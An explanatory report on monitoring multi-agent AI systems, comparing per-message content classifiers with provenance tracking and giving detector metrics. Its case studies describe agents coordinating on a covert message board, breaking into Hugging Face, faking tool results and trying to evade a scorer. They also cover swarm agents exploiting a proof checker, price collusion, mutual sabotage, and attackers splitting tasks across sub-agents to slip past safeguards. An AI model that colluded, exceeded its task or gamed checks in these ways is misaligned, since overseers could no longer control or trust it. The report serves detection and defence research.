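# Detecting harmful coordination among AI agents: content classifiers and provenance tracking

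## What is harmful coordination among AI agents, and why can harmless messages add up to it?

Harmful coordination among AI agents is harm that depends on how the actions of several agents, or several sessions of one agent, relate to one another. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, two agents might fix prices in a chat channel, or a chain of agents might carry a trade secret out of a company while each agent does what looks like ordinary office work. Someone who checks the messages in that chain one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

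An agent here is a large language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back into the model's input, until the task ends. Many steps are tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, query a database, send an email or run code. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents connected so that the behaviour of each can depend on the others. The connection may be a message or shared memory, such as a file that one agent writes and another reads days later. An agent can also delegate, or hand part of its task to another agent, which tends to treat the request as authorised.

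Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected agents on purpose, except in coding tools where a lead agent starts several workers. But agents acting for different people in one organisation could already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

The trace of a run of such a system is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, memory writes and approvals. A monitor is any system that watches agents and flags or blocks their actions, and its observation view is the part of the activity it can see. Some monitors judge content. A message-level classifier, often another language model, scores how harmful the text of one message or tool call looks. This requires no history and works on any text, but it ignores everything outside the text. Other monitors track provenance. They record where a piece of information or a permission came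 from and what has happened to it since, then check the next step against that record. Provenance tracking works only if the systems that handle the information keep the record, and it does little against a message whose words are themselves harmful, such as a threat.

### The Alpha and Beta example

Suppose that a company called Alpha makes pumps and a company called Beta distributes them. Alpha runs two agents, A and B. Agent C works for Beta. Five messages pass:

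1. A calls a tool to read Alpha's restricted price file.
2. A asks B to summarise the file in three sentences.
3. B answers: "A pump costs 50 euros. Distributors pay 40 euros. Both prices hold until 31 March."
4. A sends those three sentences to C.
5. C enters a bid in a customer's tender: "10,000 pumps at 48 euros each."

Alpha's sales manager allows the prices in the file to go to Beta only for selling Alpha's pumps, only after the manager has approved, and only through an agent with permission to share them. In the ordinary version, all three conditions are met and nothing is wrong. The manager approved at 10:00, A wrote to C at 10:05, and Beta buys a pump for 40 euros and offers it for 48. The next cases keep the five messages word for word and change one fact at a time.

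If C works for Gamma, a rival pump maker, instead of Beta, a competitor now has Alpha's confidential prices. The 48 euros that was a distributor's resale price is now a rival's bid, two euros below Alpha's price. The only difference between the two cases is in whatever register records whose agent C is.

If C is back at Beta and the manager's approval comes at 10:10, the log contains the same entries as before in a different order, but A had no authority to send anything at 10:05. If the manager had refused, the prices would already have been sent. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) formalized rules that depend on order in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*. They wrote norms for passing on personal information in a logic that can refer to past and future actions, and showed that several questions about compliance reduce to standard procedures of temporal logic.

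If instead the approval stands but A has permission only to read the file, not to share it, step 1 is still allowed but step 4 is a breach. Access controls that check only whether an agent may open a file don't detect the breach. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how agents disclose information through tool calls, also distinguishes authorised access from authorised transfer. For instance, sharing a postal address may be appropriate when arranging a delivery but inappropriate when requesting product support.

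The last change is to C's goal. Beta has started making its own pumps and has instructed C to use Alpha's prices to sell them. The prices went to the right company, with approval, through an agent with the right permission, but C used them for a purpose the rule excludes. This version is the hardest for Alpha to catch because C's instructions are stored on Beta's computers, so even a complete record of activity inside Alpha would not include them.

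A monitor that receives only the text of the five messages gets the same input in the harmless version and all four harmful ones, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. Using a more capable model would not solve this. Real messages usually contain other details, such as signatures, greetings, and mentions of a deadline or a client, which a good classifier can use. Only experiments can show how often the relation that distinguishes harmful versions from harmless ones can be detected from the text.

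The idea that circumstances can make a flow of information right or wrong predates AI agents. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means keeping flows of information in line with the norms of their setting. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions on the flow). If any of them changes, whether the flow is acceptable may change too. Swapping Beta for Gamma changes the recipient, and moving the approval breaks the transmission principle. The theory concerns personal information, and Alpha's prices are not personal, so it applies here only by analogy, but its five parameters fit company secrets well enough.

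Nissenbaum also asked whether the norms for a piece of information cover new information inferred from it, which bears on step 3. B's three sentences are no longer the price file, so if a system attaches the restriction only to the file, the restriction is no longer attached to the information by the time A writes to C.

### What interaction contributes to a failure

A failure in a system with several agents is not necessarily a failure of coordination. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguished four roles that interaction can play in a failure. Where it applies, their test is to remove the relation between agents, for example by cutting the link between two of them, and see what happens to the failure. They call each participating agent a "principal", a word most writers use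 for the person or organisation behind the agent.

A failure is inherited if it stays much the same when the other agents are removed. For example, agent A might read a web page with a hidden instruction to post the price file on a public site, and obey it. A would have done the same with no other agents around.

Interaction among agents amplifies a failure when the failure could have happened without it but becomes more likely, longer-lasting or more far-reaching. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, compared single agents with multi-agent systems on 4,979 pairs of traces. Total exposure of private data was 1.6 times as high in the multi-agent systems. Their final outputs leaked less than those of single agents (27.2% against 43.2%), and the whole increase came from internal channels that a single agent does not have. Whether interaction made leakage worse therefore depends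 on which channels are counted, and an auditor who read only the final outputs would have concluded that it reduced leakage.

Other failures appear only when agents or steps combine. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents a table that was harmless by itself. In their illustration, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows who bought what, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases when the defending agents used only step-by-step reasoning. The attacker started with a correct plan of which agents to ask for what, so an unaided attacker would probably succeed less often.

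Finally, some failures can only occur in a group of agents. Suppose Alpha has three agents review every bid independently and follows the majority. If two of them agree on their votes in advance, the majority is weaker evidence than Alpha assumes, even when the votes are correct. Independence is a relation between agents, so cutting the links between them would remove the property being studied. For such cases, Yang and colleagues call for experiments that keep the group and vary the relation under study, which most of the relevant benchmarks in their review do not do.

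Composition also takes different forms, and they matter for anyone who hopes to stop a failure by removing one message. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, measured how much each message supports a forbidden action. Let M be the set of all messages and h the model's leaning towards the action over a stated alternative, such as turning monitoring off over keeping it on (technically, the log-odds, held within bounds). For a message i, there are two quantities:

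- necessity, the support lost when i alone is removed: h(M) − h(M without i)
- sufficiency, the support that i supplies alone: h(only i) − h(no messages)

When an action needs two messages together, neither is sufficient alone, and deleting either one prevents the action. When two messages make the same case, either is sufficient, so deleting only one achieves little. In constructed conversations with three interchangeable messages, deleting the single most necessary message left violations at 99%, while deleting the group that the method selected reduced them to 10%.

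Chidichimo also let agents write their own messages in a software-deployment task with a rule that audit logging must stay on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, 61% rested on redundant messages and only 5% on messages that the action needed jointly. The usual picture of harmless messages adding up is a jigsaw, each message holding one piece, and here repetition was far more common. I would be too quick to generalise, though, to take the 5% at face value:

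 in the constructed conversations, 83% of the harmful cases built on three jointly required messages failed to qualify for analysis at all.

Finding the messages behind an action also doesn't show that the action was wrong. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, the same deletions cut correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%. Likewise, step 4 is necessary for C's bid whether or not Alpha's manager approved it, so someone still has to consult the rule to judge whether the action was wrong.

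### Collusion, manipulation and accident

The same five messages can also have different origins. A and C may be colluding, meaning that both have instructions or plans aimed at the leak. Reid and colleagues call collusion explicit when agents discuss their strategy openly, tacit when they converge by watching each other's actions, and steganographic when they hide the signal inside something else. In one example of explicit collusion, OpenAI's agents discussed their strategy on an unsanctioned message board during the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

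An outsider may instead have manipulated one agent. Perhaps A read a web page on which an attacker had written that C belongs to Alpha. A then shares the prices with C as if C were a colleague, although neither Alpha nor Beta planned this. Planted instructions can also spread from agent to agent if they cause each one to pass them on.

Sometimes no agent is to blame. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. This only wasted time, but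 the same mechanism would work equally well for a false approval.

A monitor can catch a breach of Alpha's rule without establishing which of these happened, but the repair depends on the cause. Alpha might shut down a colluding agent, block the page that misled A, or correct a shared file. Some accidents have no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues hold that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

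### How to measure a detector

Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. With the same two rates but only 10 harmful runs in 10,000, the monitor would raise about 8 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

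Any one of these numbers can mislead badly without the others. Chidichimo had language models warn of violations before an agent acted. He set the alarm thresholds under neutral conditions, then applied them to agents under incentives or pressure. GPT-6 Astra's warnings were correct (precision 1.00), but it missed 99% of violations (recall 0.01).

Most monitors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If three harmful runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that assigns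 one fixed score to each text gets exactly 0.5 on the harmless and harmful versions of the Alpha and Beta messages, because every pair is a tie.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per run. If the monitor checks every message and a single alarm stops the run, even a 1% rate per message can stop many harmless runs. For independent checks, *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the rate for the whole run as 1 − (1 − α)^K, where α is the false-positive rate per step and K is the number of steps. At 1% per step, a harmless run of five messages sets off an alarm about 5% of the time, and a harmless run of fifty messages about 39% of the time.

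## Has harmful coordination between AI agents happened, and who could have seen it?

Harmful coordination between AI agents has happened, and the best-documented case began inside OpenAI. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep the agents apart and limit their internet access. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, and in July about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk and colleagues published their investigation the same day. The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

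### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents shared one service, a repository called Artifactory from which they installed software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for an upload. Other agents found such notes while probing the repository and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them write there, so they did not need to break in. Because the credentials were shared, nobody could tell from a login alone which agent had written what.

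The chronology below follows OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
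| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought the repository down and set off another alarm | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the repository offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI mentions no alarm | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI mentions no alarm | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
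| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |

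People at OpenAI saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the second time they understood what it was. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. In early July the responders handled it as a security problem. They closed holes in the repository and reported a flaw to its developer, while the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

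Rebuilding the repository erased the messages but did not change the research model behind most of the incident, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, so counting contacts between agents would not have revealed the change.

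Even the alarm on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. The connection emerged only when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's repository during its investigation. This was evidence of provenance, and matching it required records from both companies.

### How agents took over one another's goals

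Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own tests, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

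Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board. Late on 8 July, an agent started writing entries into the repository and later used them to ask for help with a task it had judged impossible. Within hours of that request, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

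The agents soon worked out how to compute the secret strings, which would have earned them a pass. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because the agents hoped to find out there how the scorer worked.

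In the process, an agent's own task could become secondary. A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point worked on tasks that stemmed from its assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own run so that the others could learn from the result. One of them concluded "Sacrifice rational" when it still had most of its budget left.

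When a way into Hugging Face opened on 11 July, hundreds of agents stopped their current work. Of 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board, over 90% joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The models listed information about the scorer, or access to it, as a motive for 97 agents, an assignment or a division of labour for 25, and helping the other agents for 21. The researchers did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, few agents needed to be told to join, because they had already adopted the group's goal.

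Many also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was out of scope but went on anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents began to use the board in place of a principal. One that wanted to email a dataset's owner asked on the board for consent, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

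The agents also had a provenance problem, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A valid signature shows who gave an order but not whether the sender had the right to give it, and in this case no sender had that right.

### What other monitors would have caught

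OpenAI says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' output in these tests as unsafe. That is plausible but not very informative, because ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, and the same classifiers would presumably flag an agent that attacked only its assigned target. The break-in differed from the permitted attack in whose computer the agent was attacking, and with whose permission.

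A second production safeguard, called auto-review, uses another model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI gives no number of runs and no false-positive rate, so the result is weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that its production instructions and software made agents far less likely to attack infrastructure in the first place, but this finding doesn't measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

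The agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, was probably the richest source of evidence. One agent that discovered the board called it "a covert mailbox among agents". Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. OpenAI also made the estimate after it had learned what to look for.

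An earlier alert would have helped only if responders had also acted differently than they did on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in July.

Recorded tool calls were less trustworthy than the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the results of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. A monitor reading the transcripts they received would have taken some false outputs for real ones. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but this claim appears in a passage about training, so the two findings may concern different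 runs. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning because they assumed that the scorer would not look at it. Agents that expect a monitor to read their reasoning may behave differently.

Having the records is also not enough to understand them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the copy summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

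### A campaign that humans divided up

OpenAI's agents found each other without anyone's help, but people coordinated the agents in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 broke its campaign into pieces and delegated them to sub-agents running on Anthropic's model Claude to get past the safeguards.

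This case poses almost the opposite detection problem from the OpenAI case. Sub-agents that each do a piece of the work don't need a secret message board, and they may have no plan to reveal in their reasoning, because the plan belongs to the operator. Someone who reads one session can find a plausible technical request and an agent that carries it out in good faith. The target sees only what reaches its own network. The company that runs the model is better placed to detect the attack because all the sessions pass through its servers, but only if it combines evidence across sessions and accounts instead of judging each request separately.

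### How common is it?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, though these incidents may each have involved only one agent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI agents. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. Anderson lists a case in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malware.

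So the Hugging Face case was probably not a fluke, but nobody can calculate from these reports how often such cases happen. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and only about 1,200 of them used the board. Of those already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Neither figure applies to an office agent with a solvable task and its normal safeguards switched on. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board.

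About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and they were reading the same messages, so the 700 attackers did not decide independently. They are closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often a group of agents turns to an attack.

Coordination is also more likely to be discovered when it involves conspicuous behavior. The alarms at OpenAI went off because agents scanned a network, crashed a server and used accounts in strange ways. A group that had only traded answers to test questions might not have set off any.

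### A cheat that spread through a shared library

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the setting and keep the records. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026, followed 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents shared a library of results and had 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers warned them in their instructions that exploits would earn no credit. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not planned to test honesty.

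One agent found a flaw that made the proof checker accept fake proofs. Other agents saw the accepted fakes in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes agents had submitted fake solutions to all the remaining problems. About 14% of the agents cheated. One of them wrote that it had noticed the others succeeding despite the warning and then "joined the race".

About a quarter of the agents instead audited proofs, boycotted the task or filed complaints. According to tbreak, a technology site, no human had alerted them. One agent asked another about proofs it could not follow. The second agent looked them up in the library, found that they contained no real mathematics, named several of the agents responsible and announced a formal complaint to the organisers. Another agent demanded disqualifications and stopped proving theorems in protest.

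The monitor in this experiment judged each submission by its content alone, and it passed one fake after another. The auditing agents had the same text, but they could also use the library to compare submissions and see who had made them. The cheat both spread and was exposed through the library, which is a good argument for keeping the channels between agents open and auditable. If the cheating agents had communicated privately, the flaw might have spread more slowly, but the other agents would have had nothing to inspect. Openness is not enough, however. Import AI points out that the agents who tried to counter the cheating lacked the tools to do so, and complaints help only if someone with the power to stop the run reads them.

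A quarter of the agents objected here, whereas none of the 1,200 agents at OpenAI alerted a human. The two groups differed in model, task and instructions, and some of OpenAI's agents noted that they had no obvious way to reach anyone, so the comparison can't show which of these factors explains the gap. The 14% figure also comes from a single swarm in which one agent happened to find a flaw, and it would have been zero if no agent had found it.

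### Price-fixing and sabotage without instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which nobody asked for collusion or conflict. In one, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods in a simulated market, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". A monitor that read the channel could easily have detected messages this explicit.

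Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. A monitor would have had no messages to read, and equal prices are weak evidence of an agreement because copies of one model tend to act alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A monitor that treats similar behaviour as a sign of coordination would raise many false alarms among such agents.

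Agents that behave similarly can do damage without coordinating. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. Each request was legitimate, and the harm came entirely from their number. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

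In the sabotage experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time. All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs. They also installed malicious code disguised as another agent's work, so anyone who attributed the code by the name on it would have blamed the wrong agent.

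These runs do provide frequencies, but only for a conflict that Anthropic had built in. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But in some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and later reversed this and agreed to a truce, so an auditor who looked only at the end of the run would have missed the attack.

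## What can a classifier that reads one message at a time detect, and what can it not?

A message-level classifier is easy to add to a system because developers don't have to change the agents and can run as many copies as the traffic requires. It works well when the message itself contains the evidence, such as when one agent asks another for a file of passwords.

### Rules, trained detectors and language-model judges

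The simplest classifier is a list of rules, which are fixed patterns that a program searches for in each message. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) uses four such rules in a prototype that monitors agents planning a trip. One matches phrases such as "developer mode", which attackers use to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Checking a message against the rules takes well under a millisecond, and a person can see exactly why a rule raised an alarm. But a rule misses an attack that is worded differently, and it flags a harmless message that quotes an attack.

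A trained detector learns from examples instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method Anthropic uses to protect its model Claude. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, generate many examples from it, and train one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. If a new threat appears, they extend the list and generate more examples. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic, the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's evaluation, but required 23.7% more computation.

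*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the compute needed for classification by using a cascade. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes while it writes, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Google's cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also starts with a probe, and a language model judges only the cases where the probe's result is uncertain.

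Cunningham and colleagues also changed the classifier so that it judges a reply together with the prompt that led to it. The older version judged the reply without the prompt. People paid to attack the older version found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, against 2 in 226,000 for the newer one. The newer version's rate is less than half the older one's, although a count of two makes the comparison rough.

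A detector trained on one kind of harm may do poorly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the planted instructions, with 10% false alarms. A planted instruction to forward a file may contain nothing offensive or dangerous as text; it is wrong because an outsider gave it.

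The third option is to use a general-purpose language model. The developer describes in a prompt what counts as harmful, and the model returns a score, usually with a reason. This method needs no training data and can recognise an attack phrased in unfamiliar words, but it is far slower than a rule.

### How well the Sentinel Agents prototype worked

Gosmar and Dahl compared rules and language-model judges on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. They made the harmless half hard to classify by including quotations of attacks, authorised data exports and discussions of security flaws. The judges were Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, two small models that ran on a laptop.

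| Monitor | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 |
| Alarm if the rules or Gemma 4 object | 419 | 84 |
| Two precise rules first, Gemma 4 for the rest | 419 | 57 |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 |

Gemma 4 caught all 100 attempts to extract data and 47 of 50 misuses of tools, but only 68 of 100 hallucinations, most of which were false or unsupported statements. A false statement may not look suspicious, so the judge needs the facts to detect it. Gemma 4 also caught every easy attack but only 93 of the 135 hard ones.

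The rules caught none of the medium or hard attacks, partly because the difficulty levels largely reflected whether an attack contained the patterns the rules match. Adding the rules to Gemma 4 produced 27 more false alarms and no new detections. Letting only the two most precise rules act on their own left the result unchanged and saved 89 calls to the model.

Qwen3 does much worse than Gemma 4 in the table, mostly because of the alarm threshold. Gosmar and Dahl chose a new threshold on half of the conversations and tested it on the other half. On the second half, Qwen3's recall rose from 40% to 69%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Comparing two judges at the same fixed threshold therefore partly measures how each model scales its scores.

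Even Gemma 4 would be hard to use as it stands. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the messages it flagged would be attacks. It also needed more than nine seconds per message, which is too slow for a live conversation, though faster hardware would help. Since another language model wrote the test messages, they may be easier for a language model to classify than attacks written by people.

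Nearly all of these messages stood alone, and the experiment did not test collusion. On a separate set of 100 longer conversations, Gosmar and Dahl tried a check that ignores content and looks for repetition, bursts of messages and unusual lengths. It flagged 40 of the 50 hostile conversations, but also all 25 in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

### When the classifier sees the danger but not the permission

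Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a classifier before any tool call that could do real damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which is somewhat more than one message. The developers left out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a call approved. They also left out the results of tool calls, where an attacker could have planted text.

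The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning reviews what the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the slower pass reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 30%.

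In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission for a drastic step that the user had not mentioned. A judge that recognised Alpha's confidential prices in a message would also have to determine what the manager had approved.

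When a lead agent hands a task to a sub-agent, a classifier watching the sub-agent sees the lead agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the lead agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. Before the results go back to the lead agent, Anthropic also reviews everything the sub-agent did. The classifier does not see tool results, so if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

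The classifier is imperfect, but it did much better than people clicking through approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but customers also accept 97% of approval prompts in ordinary use.

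The safety company Apollo Research then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's fixes lowered the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. The main fix was to give the classifier more context, such as whether an upload's destination is public or private, because the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in the other.

### One compromised agent and two colluding ones

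*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same monitors against a single malicious agent and against a pair. Several agents fixed bugs in a shared codebase, and the attackers among them tried to insert a security flaw. One monitor judged each message or tool call without any history. Another was also given all of the same agent's earlier actions. Both used the small model GPT-5 Nano.

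| What the monitor read | Successful attacks by one compromised agent | Successful attacks by a colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 30% |
| One message or tool call | 12% | 30% |
| One agent's messages and tool calls so far | 12% | 34% |

A line of code that opens a security hole is suspicious wherever it appears, which explains the large drop for the single agent. Colluding agents could divide the work so that each edit looked harmless. Reading one agent's history did not help, presumably because the monitor kept a separate history for each agent and never compared them.

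Each figure comes from 50 runs. For the colluding pair, the data are compatible with the per-message monitor lowering or raising the success rate by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The attacks also followed fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor would probably succeed more often than these results suggest.

The per-message monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents could retry, so they still completed about as many tasks as before. A higher threshold removed the false blocks but raised the compromised agent's success rate back to 30%.

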